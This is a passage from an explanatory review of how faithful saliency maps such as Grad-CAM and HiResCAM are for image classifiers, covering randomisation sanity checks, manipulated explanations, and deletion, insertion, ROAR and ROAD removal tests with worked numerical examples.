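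In medical scans, Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, used 36,316 scans to train and test a network that detects 80 abnormalities. For some lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM, whose guarantee they extended to this network, highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw the Grad-CAM map might reject a sound prediction. Draelos and Carin suspect that the filters responded to light grey tissue, which these abnormalities resemble, and that the heart is even lighter.

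They also measured how much of each map fell inside the organs where the abnormality occurs. HiResCAM scored 27.6% and Grad-CAM 21.4%, but this network had been trained with a penalty on HiResCAM values outside those organs. Without the penalty, the scores were 20.7% and 20.1%, so the average difference was small, even though individual maps could differ greatly.

### Heat behind a wall

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They started from VGG-16, whose last feature maps have 14 rows, and permanently set to zero every weight connecting the lower nine rows to the first fully connected layer. Because of convolution, the remaining rows also depend on some pixels below them, but the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the prediction. After training on ImageNet,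 the network still ranked the right class first for 66.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden strip. They joined pieces of real photographs for the first set and used an image generator for the second. They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values in the strip and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49%, and a faithful map would score zero.

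| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have the same fault even though they don't use gradients, so the cause is giving each feature map a single weight, however the method calculates it. If a filter that responds to fur gets a positive weight because of the visible animal, that weight also applies where the filter responds to the hidden animal, so the heatmap highlights both.

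HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, even though the network could use pixels from more than half of that area. Those pixels affected the prediction through grid cells higher in the picture, so HiResCAM shows their contribution there.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. The weights are random, except that those for the lower half of the grid are zero, so the network ignores that half. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position has a positive lower bound that grows with the brightness of the pixels beneath it. The same bound applies to both halves of the grid. The result depends partly on Grad-CAM setting negative values to zero. The weighted sum at each position is equally likely to be positive or negative,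 so this step makes the average positive. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM can assign positive values to image content the network ignores, but not how strong the effect is after training.

Few real networks ignore a fixed strip of the picture, but many face recognition networks treat each position differently because they have no pooling before the fully connected layer. Zhang and Günther tested Grad-CAM on such networks against a relative of HiResCAM that multiplies position by position and then adds only the positive products. The task was to decide whether a frontal and a profile photograph showed the same person. As they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, the largest network's accuracy averaged 74.9% with Grad-CAM's ranking and 59.3% with the other method's. Lower is better here because it means the ranking found pixels the network needed. As they restored pixels in the same order,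 accuracy averaged 85.2% with Grad-CAM's ranking and 94.4% with the other method's, and higher is better.

### The case for averaging

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives a reason to average the gradients over each feature map anyway. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, whereas feature maps preserve the layout of the picture, so using a single weight per map keeps more of the reliable information. Cai also shows that if the score behaves linearly, HiResCAM's value at each position is that position's Shapley value, the average effect that SHAP tries to estimate. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients, its values have this property only in special cases, such as when the gradients are equal across each map.

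If noise were the main problem, Grad-CAM's averaging should help it in deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked pixels first and track the class probability. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 180 brain scans and 180 photographs. The average class probability, where lower is better, was 0.465 with Grad-CAM and 0.442 with HiResCAM on the scans, and 0.361 and 0.341 on the photographs. HiResCAM did slightly better on both, and it also had the better average when pixels were restored. But Grad-CAM had a slightly lower median for deletion on the scans. These results give no sign that averaging makes maps more faithful, nor do they show that it makes them much less faithful in these networks.

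Averaging does help a map cover a large object. In the same study, Grad-CAM overlapped the boxes around objects in photographs by 37.8%, compared with 34.8% for HiResCAM. For brain tumours, which are much smaller, HiResCAM had the higher overlap, at 14.4% compared with 11.8% for Grad-CAM. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) also notes that averaging can miss small or low-contrast features. It describes SSG-CAM, a gentler way to reduce noise by smoothing the gradients with a bell-shaped filter.

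Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose another compromise. They arrange the gradients in a matrix with one row per position and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each value with its column's average, which treats each map's importance as spread evenly over the picture. They instead use singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix by a few simple patterns, to find the spatial patterns that best fit the gradients. They prove that Grad-CAM's approximation is never closer to the true gradients than the best single pattern, and that it is equally close only if an even spread is itself a best fit.

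On the brain scans, the method's map for a single layer typically put 2.19 times as much of its heat on the tumour as a uniform map would, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. But the method used at most three patterns, and even the first five captured only 63% to 69% of the squared gradients. It also did slightly worse than HiResCAM in the deletion test on both sets of images. The method therefore locates the tumour better, but that doesn't make it more faithful.

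### Enlarging a coarse grid

Grad-CAM can place even a correct grid value over the wrong pixels, because a cell's receptive field (all the pixels that can influence it) is usually much larger than the block of pixels beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that in the worst case the heatmap leaves out the pixel responsible for the prediction.

To find which pixels a cell depends on, Zhang and Günther changed the picture in small steps to push that cell's activations towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In two deep face recognition networks, cells in the top row of the grid depended on the centre of the face. In a shallower one, they depended on pixels close to their own positions. Zhang and Günther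 give only a few examples, which show that cells can depend on pixels away from their own positions but not how often this happens.

Several methods change the enlargement step. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) spreads each cell's value in a bell shape, since pixels near the middle of a receptive field tend to have the most influence. This better represents the wide area that influences each cell, but it cannot correct for a receptive field whose centre has shifted. *FeatUp* (2024) uses a trained model to enlarge the feature maps from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before computing the heatmap.

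Zhang and Günther's method, FAME, avoids the grid by changing the picture to lower the class score and marking the pixels that changed most. In a removal test on ImageNet where higher scores are better, FAME scored 0.425 to Grad-CAM's 0.267 with the top 10% of pixels removed. With 50% removed, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, 2.256 to 2.167, so FAME's advantage was in finding the most important pixels.

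The grid also limits how small an object a heatmap can locate. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object must cover about four cells, two in each direction, before the map's peak can reliably fall inside it. Pituitary tumours in their scans covered less than one cell of an 8 by 8 grid on average. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans and HiResCAM's in 5.7%. Their own method reached 7.3% with the same grid and 27.7% when they added a map from a 30 by 30 grid. The network was the same with and without the finer map, so the coarse grid must account for many of the misses. Some of the remaining misses may be faithful, because the classifier could have relied on tissue outside the tumour.

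### Dropping negative values

HiResCAM's usual display, like Grad-CAM's, omits negative values. In the first example, the visible part of its map therefore adds up to 8, although the score is only 4. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign of confusion between several classes in the picture, which explains why suppressing them improves localisation. But the regions that counted against "dog" may be the most useful part of the map for someone investigating why a classifier missed a dog.

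It also matters whether a method drops negative values before or after adding the feature maps. Suppose two feature maps contribute 3 and −3 at the same position. HiResCAM adds them first and gets zero. LayerCAM discards negative gradients before adding, and the variant from the face recognition test discards negative products, so both get 3 and highlight a position whose net contribution is zero. Cai criticises these two methods and Grad-CAM++ on the grounds that locating objects is not the same as explaining a prediction.

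Keeping the sign of Grad-CAM values requires only a colour scale centred on zero, with no extra pass through the network. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that predict human judgments of image authenticity, colours positive values red and negative ones blue.

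## Does the map change when the network has learned something different?

Researchers built networks that ignored part of the picture, which let them show that Grad-CAM highlights unused regions. Nobody knows which regions an ordinary classifier ignores, but a weaker requirement still applies. A map that describes what a network learned should look different once the network has learned something else, or nothing at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this requirement into two randomisation tests, which some popular methods failed.

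### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces the network's weights with random numbers and compares maps of the same picture before and after. Adebayo and colleagues mostly worked backwards from the output, randomising the last layer, then the last two, and so on until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact, to see which layers a map depends on.

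For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new copy of the network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map stays the same after such training, it can't have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

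The researchers used Inception v3, a convolutional network, for ImageNet photographs and randomised it in 17 steps. They ran the label test on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

The researchers compared maps by eye and with several measures. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of pixel importance matches in two maps, and the researchers computed it with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. All of these measures equal 1 for identical maps, and they were close to 0 when the researchers compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise.

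### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed as the weights became random, and when the network had learned shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed the same on every network, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps whether the network was trained or completely random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

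Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high using absolute values, but with signs included, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The three-pixel model from the beginning shows how both can happen. Its weights of 5, 2 and −1 gave contributions of 0.5, 1.8 and −0.4. With weights of −2, −3 and 1 instead, the contributions become −0.2, −2.7 and 0.4. Pixel 2 is so bright that it still dominates a map without signs, although it now counts against the class. The effect is stronger for handwritten digits. Their background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient, and the digit always shows in the map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based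 Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts that later work found Integrated Gradients passes the weight test once the comparison keeps the signs.

Grad-CAM passes less clearly than its reputation suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two failing methods, so whether it passes depends on which comparison one trusts. A Grad-CAM map might change little because randomising the layers above the feature maps alters the weight of each feature map but not the feature maps themselves. In the earlier example with the dog and the cat, new weights could move the highlighted area from one animal to the other. But if both filters had responded in the same corner, any weights with a positive total would have highlighted that corner.

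### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a trained network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with common saliency maps and found a striking resemblance, especially to guided backpropagation and its variants. The edges often coincide with the object that the network named, but a bird's outline in a saliency map does not show that the network recognised the bird by its outline, because an edge detector would draw the same outline even if the network were random.

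Adebayo and colleagues worked out why this happens in a very small network with one 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU, whose score is the sum of the resulting feature map. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that touch it at positions where the filter's result is positive. In an evenly coloured area, all nine positions are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some positions are positive and others are not, so the gradient varies between pixels and the edge stands out. Both random and trained filters produce this effect. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

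They also cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who concluded that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image. This would explain why its maps are sharp and insensitive to the weights.

### An error in the original results

Part of the failure came from a bug in the original results for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie*. Guided backpropagation still fails after the correction, because its maps don't depend on the network's last layer. Sixt and colleagues examined eight methods that change the rules of the backward pass, including layer-wise relevance propagation, and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the later layers.

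This is a serious fault because the network distinguishes between classes in its last layer. It fits the earlier finding that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog". *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) also notes that guided backpropagation and relevance propagation behave similarly, and criticises existing theories for describing such behaviour without predicting new cases.

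In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on eight methods. Every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights, which is consistent with the original division.

### Did the choice of pictures decide the outcome?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticize the tests for using pictures of a single object. An MNIST image, for example, contains only a digit. A trained network has to use the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it because nothing else is there. Both maps should then show the digit, so the method can't be judged by their similarity. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures the researcher tests it on.

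They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map would differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks, even on an intact digit.

In another experiment, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. They also placed small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object relevant to the label.

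Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients. They compared maps by eye, and only for these two methods, but their evidence does refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. The result is less reassuring for someone debugging an ordinary classifier of centred, single objects, because on such pictures a guided backpropagation map may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, sensibly concludes that a failure should be attributed to a combination of method, network and task, not to the method alone.

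### Why noise scores well

Binder and colleagues started from conflicting results in two tests. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation do badly in the weight test, but they picked out regions that mattered more to the prediction than those chosen by plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Binder and colleagues measured this by blurring the regions each method ranked highest, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks.

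One cause is the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB their covariance, and C a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. The test then registers a near-total change. A program that ignored the network and printed random speckle would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so plain gradients may owe part of their good result to being noisy.

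The other cause is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. Binder and colleagues give three reasons for this.

- If the lower layers don't respond to a region, no upper layer can make use of it. In a VGG-16 network with random upper layers, smooth areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant.
- Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The map barely changed, and this was correct, since the network's output had barely changed either.
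- Strong activations tend to dominate whatever the random weights are. Suppose that two equally large groups of activations feed a neuron and that those in one group are at least ten times as strong. By a theorem that Binder and colleagues prove, the weaker group has a chance of at most about 3% of making the larger positive contribution.

They acknowledge that both kinds of test can be criticised. Blurring parts of a picture creates unnatural images, and randomising layers creates networks that nobody would use. They accept the original principle that a map should depend on the weights, but recommend using the weight test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass by how much their maps change.

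### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove these faults. Their Smooth test averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before the maps are compared, and randomises the network from the first layer upwards. With the noise reduced, the gradient-based methods lost much of their advantage. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

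Their Efficient test does without a similarity measure. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of scores in each bin. The result is the relative rise in entropy once the whole network is random. If 90% of a map's scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomisation spreads them evenly over the two bins, it rises to 0.693, and the test score is (0.693 − 0.325) / 0.325, or about 1.13. The reasoning is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so its map should be less orderly.

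This version placed guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original ranking. It also usually gave random maps a lower score than the original test did. But in some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a random map, which probably reflects the test as well as Grad-CAM. Entropy depends on how many scores are high, not where they are. If randomisation moved all the high scores from the dog to the grass, the entropy would stay the same and the test would record no change.

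Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results after minor disturbances to the picture or the network and different results after major ones. In each of 16 combinations of network, data and methods, one of the repaired tests scored highest, between 0.55 and 0.74. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. All the saliency methods responded to the weights to some degree, so all passed the yes-or-no check, but none scored well in absolute terms.

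Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, addressed the lack of a pass mark. They randomised one layer at a time in five networks, compared maps for 900 ImageNet photographs, and required an average SSIM of no more than 0.99. All seven methods passed, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, although these two had the lowest sensitivity on VGG-16 and both ResNets. The threshold is very lenient, because on the scale it comes from, people rate the similarity of images with an SSIM between 0.95 and 0.99 as "good". A method could therefore pass with maps that most viewers would find much alike.

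The choice of measure still affects results in current work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a vision transformer that produces its own saliency map, and compares this map before and after full randomisation. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But the rank correlation was negative, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity can stay high even when the ranking reverses, if all the values are positive and close together. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) rank their three positions in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.989.

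*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the objections by Binder and colleagues, and reports rank and edge correlations after full randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses SSIM after randomising the last three layers of a VGG-16, but only as a complementary check.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing a randomisation test shows that a saliency map depends on what the network learned. This is a useful requirement, because a map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network can't show what training did. But many unfaithful maps also meet it. Grad-CAM's maps change with the weights, yet they highlighted a strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative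 for the task.

Sensitivity to the weights has a further consequence. Anyone who controls the weights can influence the map, which is impossible with an edge detector.

### Different maps for the same prediction

A map can also change when it should not. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) found pairs of nearly identical images that received the same label but very different maps. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) could obtain a map of their own choosing by changing the image in a way people could hardly see, while the probabilities of all the classes stayed approximately the same.

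Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the shape of the function that the network computes. Images with the same score form a surface in the space of all possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Neighbouring images have nearly the same gradient where the surface is almost flat, but where it curves sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score. They prove an upper limit on how much the map can change, and this limit grows with the curvature and with the distance between the two images. The sharp fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues saw in the gradient at a single pixel are consistent with this explanation.

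Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network itself may be fragile, in which case an unstable map describes it correctly and the saliency method is not at fault. Their images and those of Dombrowski and colleagues were also deliberately constructed, so they show that maps can change this much, but not how often ordinary camera noise causes such changes. Still, whether the method or the network is at fault, a map that could have looked entirely different for an almost identical scan is weak evidence for a radiologist.

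Whoever supplies the network has even more freedom to manipulate the map. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo and colleagues (2019) altered a network's weights so that Grad-CAM and other methods gave misleading maps, while the network largely kept its accuracy. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) changed both the weights and the architecture, and could make Grad-CAM produce any map they wanted with almost no change in accuracy.

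The altered network may decide differently, in which case the new map would be accurate. Heo and colleagues raise this possibility and examine it with a removal test, because unchanged accuracy can't show whether the network still decides the same way.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders et al., 2020) gives a theoretical reason why such changes are possible. Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels. The network's predictions on them determine how the score changes from one photograph to another, but not how it changes in directions that lead away from real photographs.

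If every picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always 0.5, like a fixed grey border, then two networks with scores 3x₁ and 3x₁ + 100(x₂ − 0.5) agree on every picture. Their gradients, however, are (3, 0) and (3, 100), so a gradient map of the second network would mark the border as by far the most important region. The second network's score is indeed most sensitive to the border, but the border never helps to tell pictures apart because it is the same in all of them.

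These results matter most when the party presenting a map has an interest in what it shows. A company accused of using a forbidden feature, for instance, could supply a classifier whose maps avoid that feature. An auditor couldn't rule this out by recomputing the maps, because the distortion would lie in the network itself. Spot checks might miss it too. Viering and colleagues also built a network that gives the correct Grad-CAM map for ordinary pictures and a false one only when a particular pattern appears in the image.

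## Does the prediction change when the highlighted regions are removed?

A saliency map can change with the network's weights and still highlight regions the network never used. Removal tests check for this by deleting the regions the map ranks highest and recording how the prediction changes. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence in its original prediction should soon fall.

### Grad-CAM against occlusion

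The simplest removal test covers one patch of the image at a time and maps how the prediction changes. Selvaraju and colleagues used these occlusion maps as a reference and measured how closely other maps agreed with them on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. The average rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for an earlier method called c-MWP, 0.208 for class activation mapping, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their maps were more faithful than those of all existing methods.

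Grad-CAM beat the older methods, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak. Some of the disagreement may come from occlusion itself. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering either one may hardly lower the score, because the other is still visible. Both dogs then rank low in the occlusion map, even though the network responds to both.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, removed pixels cumulatively instead. Their deletion test ranks the pixels by importance, sets the highest-ranked ones to a constant value in small steps, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The area under the resulting curve is the map's score, and lower is better. (Attackers can also use removal curves to help detect training images.)

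Suppose that we remove a quarter of the pixels at a time, once in the map's order and once in a random order.

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, map's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability, random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

To find the area, we average the two probabilities at the ends of each step, add up the averages, and multiply by the width of a step:

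0.25 · (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325

The random order gives 0.25 · (0.85 + 0.7 + 0.45 + 0.2) = 0.55. The map's area is smaller, so the pixels it highlights mattered more than randomly chosen ones. The map's area would mean little without this comparison, because a network that loses confidence at any disturbance gives every map a small area.

The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels, most important first. A larger area under the probability curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred starting point because restoring pixels on a plain canvas can create false evidence, such as an oval region on a grey background that might look like a balloon. They didn't use blurring for deletion, because a good classifier can often guess the missing details of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

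If the fill is the same, restoring pixels from the top of the ranking produces the same pictures as removing them from the bottom, but in reverse order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses this to show that the area under either curve determines the area under the other. Insertion therefore tests whether the ranking puts unimportant pixels last, while deletion tests whether it puts important ones first. A map can do well on one test and badly on the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones. It recommends deletion because the first pictures in that test are still close to the original.

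Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | ResNet-50, deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-50, insertion (higher is better) | VGG-16, deletion | VGG-16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

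Grad-CAM came third in every column, though often only just behind LIME. RISE, the paper's own method, scored best throughout, but it needs 4,000 to 8,000 passes through the network for each map. Its masking procedure is also close to what the test measures. The comparison has no random pixel ordering as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any of the methods did.

Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with the best possible area. That makes sense if the area defines faithfulness, as they assume. But once a method has been trained on this score, a good score is no longer independent evidence, so other tests are needed. They report that their maps also do well on several of these.

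Møller and colleagues also prove that if the best set of pixels at each size contains the smaller best sets, the ranking with the best insertion area picks out the best set of every size. The area then has a clear meaning, but networks that respond to combinations of pixels needn't satisfy this condition. Suppose that pixel A alone gives a probability of 0.5, while B and C give 0.1 separately and 0.9 together. The best single pixel is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can be best at both sizes.

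### Pictures unlike any in the training data

The main objection to these curves is that a photograph with a third of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything the network was trained on. The network's confidence may fall because the missing pixels supported the prediction, or simply because the altered image is so different from the training images.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to about 0.5% on the altered ones. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

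An artificial data set shows how this test can mislead without retraining. Each example had 16 features, and only four carried information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. The original model's accuracy soon fell, as if the ranking had been good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

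### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new network for every saliency method and level of removal. They compute a map for each training and test picture, replace the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour, train the network on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy. A greater fall in accuracy means a better map. They repeated each training run five times, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs.

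Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets, at every level of removal. They were also no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't beat the random ranking either, even though it uses 15 maps per image. Two variants of SmoothGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two did better, but noticed that they seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

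They didn't test Grad-CAM, but others did, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was one of three methods that clearly outperformed the rest. It was again near the top in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). In that paper, removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy.

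These results are less favourable to Grad-CAM than they look, because ROAR always scores a retrained network, not the one that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the score is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the data set. For the classifier that recognises dogs by the lawn, a faithful map highlights the grass. If we delete the grass and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the dog itself, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the faithful map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy and recommend looking for a sudden fall at higher levels of removal.

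The shape of the removed region can also reveal what was in the image. If a map marks the object and we blank it out, the hole has the object's outline, and a retrained network can learn to identify the object from that outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on black and white pictures of the holes. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs. This leak lowers the scores of maps that follow the object closely, and may partly explain why some methods did worse than random.

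### ROAD: fill the gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues responded with ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the holes hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 4 · 0.6/6 + 4 · 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

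A sound test should rank methods similarly whether one removes the most or the least important pixels first. With a constant fill, the two rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01 after retraining. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also made much less difference with the new fill. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other, up from 0.15 and 0.09 with the constant fill. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

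Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, object that both tests reward blurry maps. They first removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs in two ways. Retrained networks still reached 71.0% accuracy when scattered random pixels were missing, but only 28.2% when one random rectangle was missing. Neither choice of pixels depends on the network, yet by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation.

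Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several saliency methods and controls. Blurring uses neither the network nor the picture, so it can't add information about what the network does, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Some of this gain could be genuine. Averaging noisy measurements adds no information either, but the average is usually closer to the truth, and a blurred gradient map may likewise rank regions better than the raw one. This explanation doesn't apply to the random rectangle, which contains no signal.

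Blurring gave no clear result for Grad-CAM because its maps are already coarse, which makes its high ROAR scores hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* suggests that smoothness may be helping Grad-CAM. Smoothing the maps of the paper's own method to test this suspicion closed the slight gap between the two methods.

### Do the tests agree with each other?

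Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ran several tests on one network, which classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 86% accuracy. They used the tests to score plain gradients, gradient times input, SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and an edge detector on all 10,000 test pictures. One test removed the pixels rated most important first, and another removed those rated least important first. A third changed one pixel at a time and checked whether the highest-rated pixels caused the largest changes in the prediction. They ran each test once with the average colour as the replacement and once with random colours.

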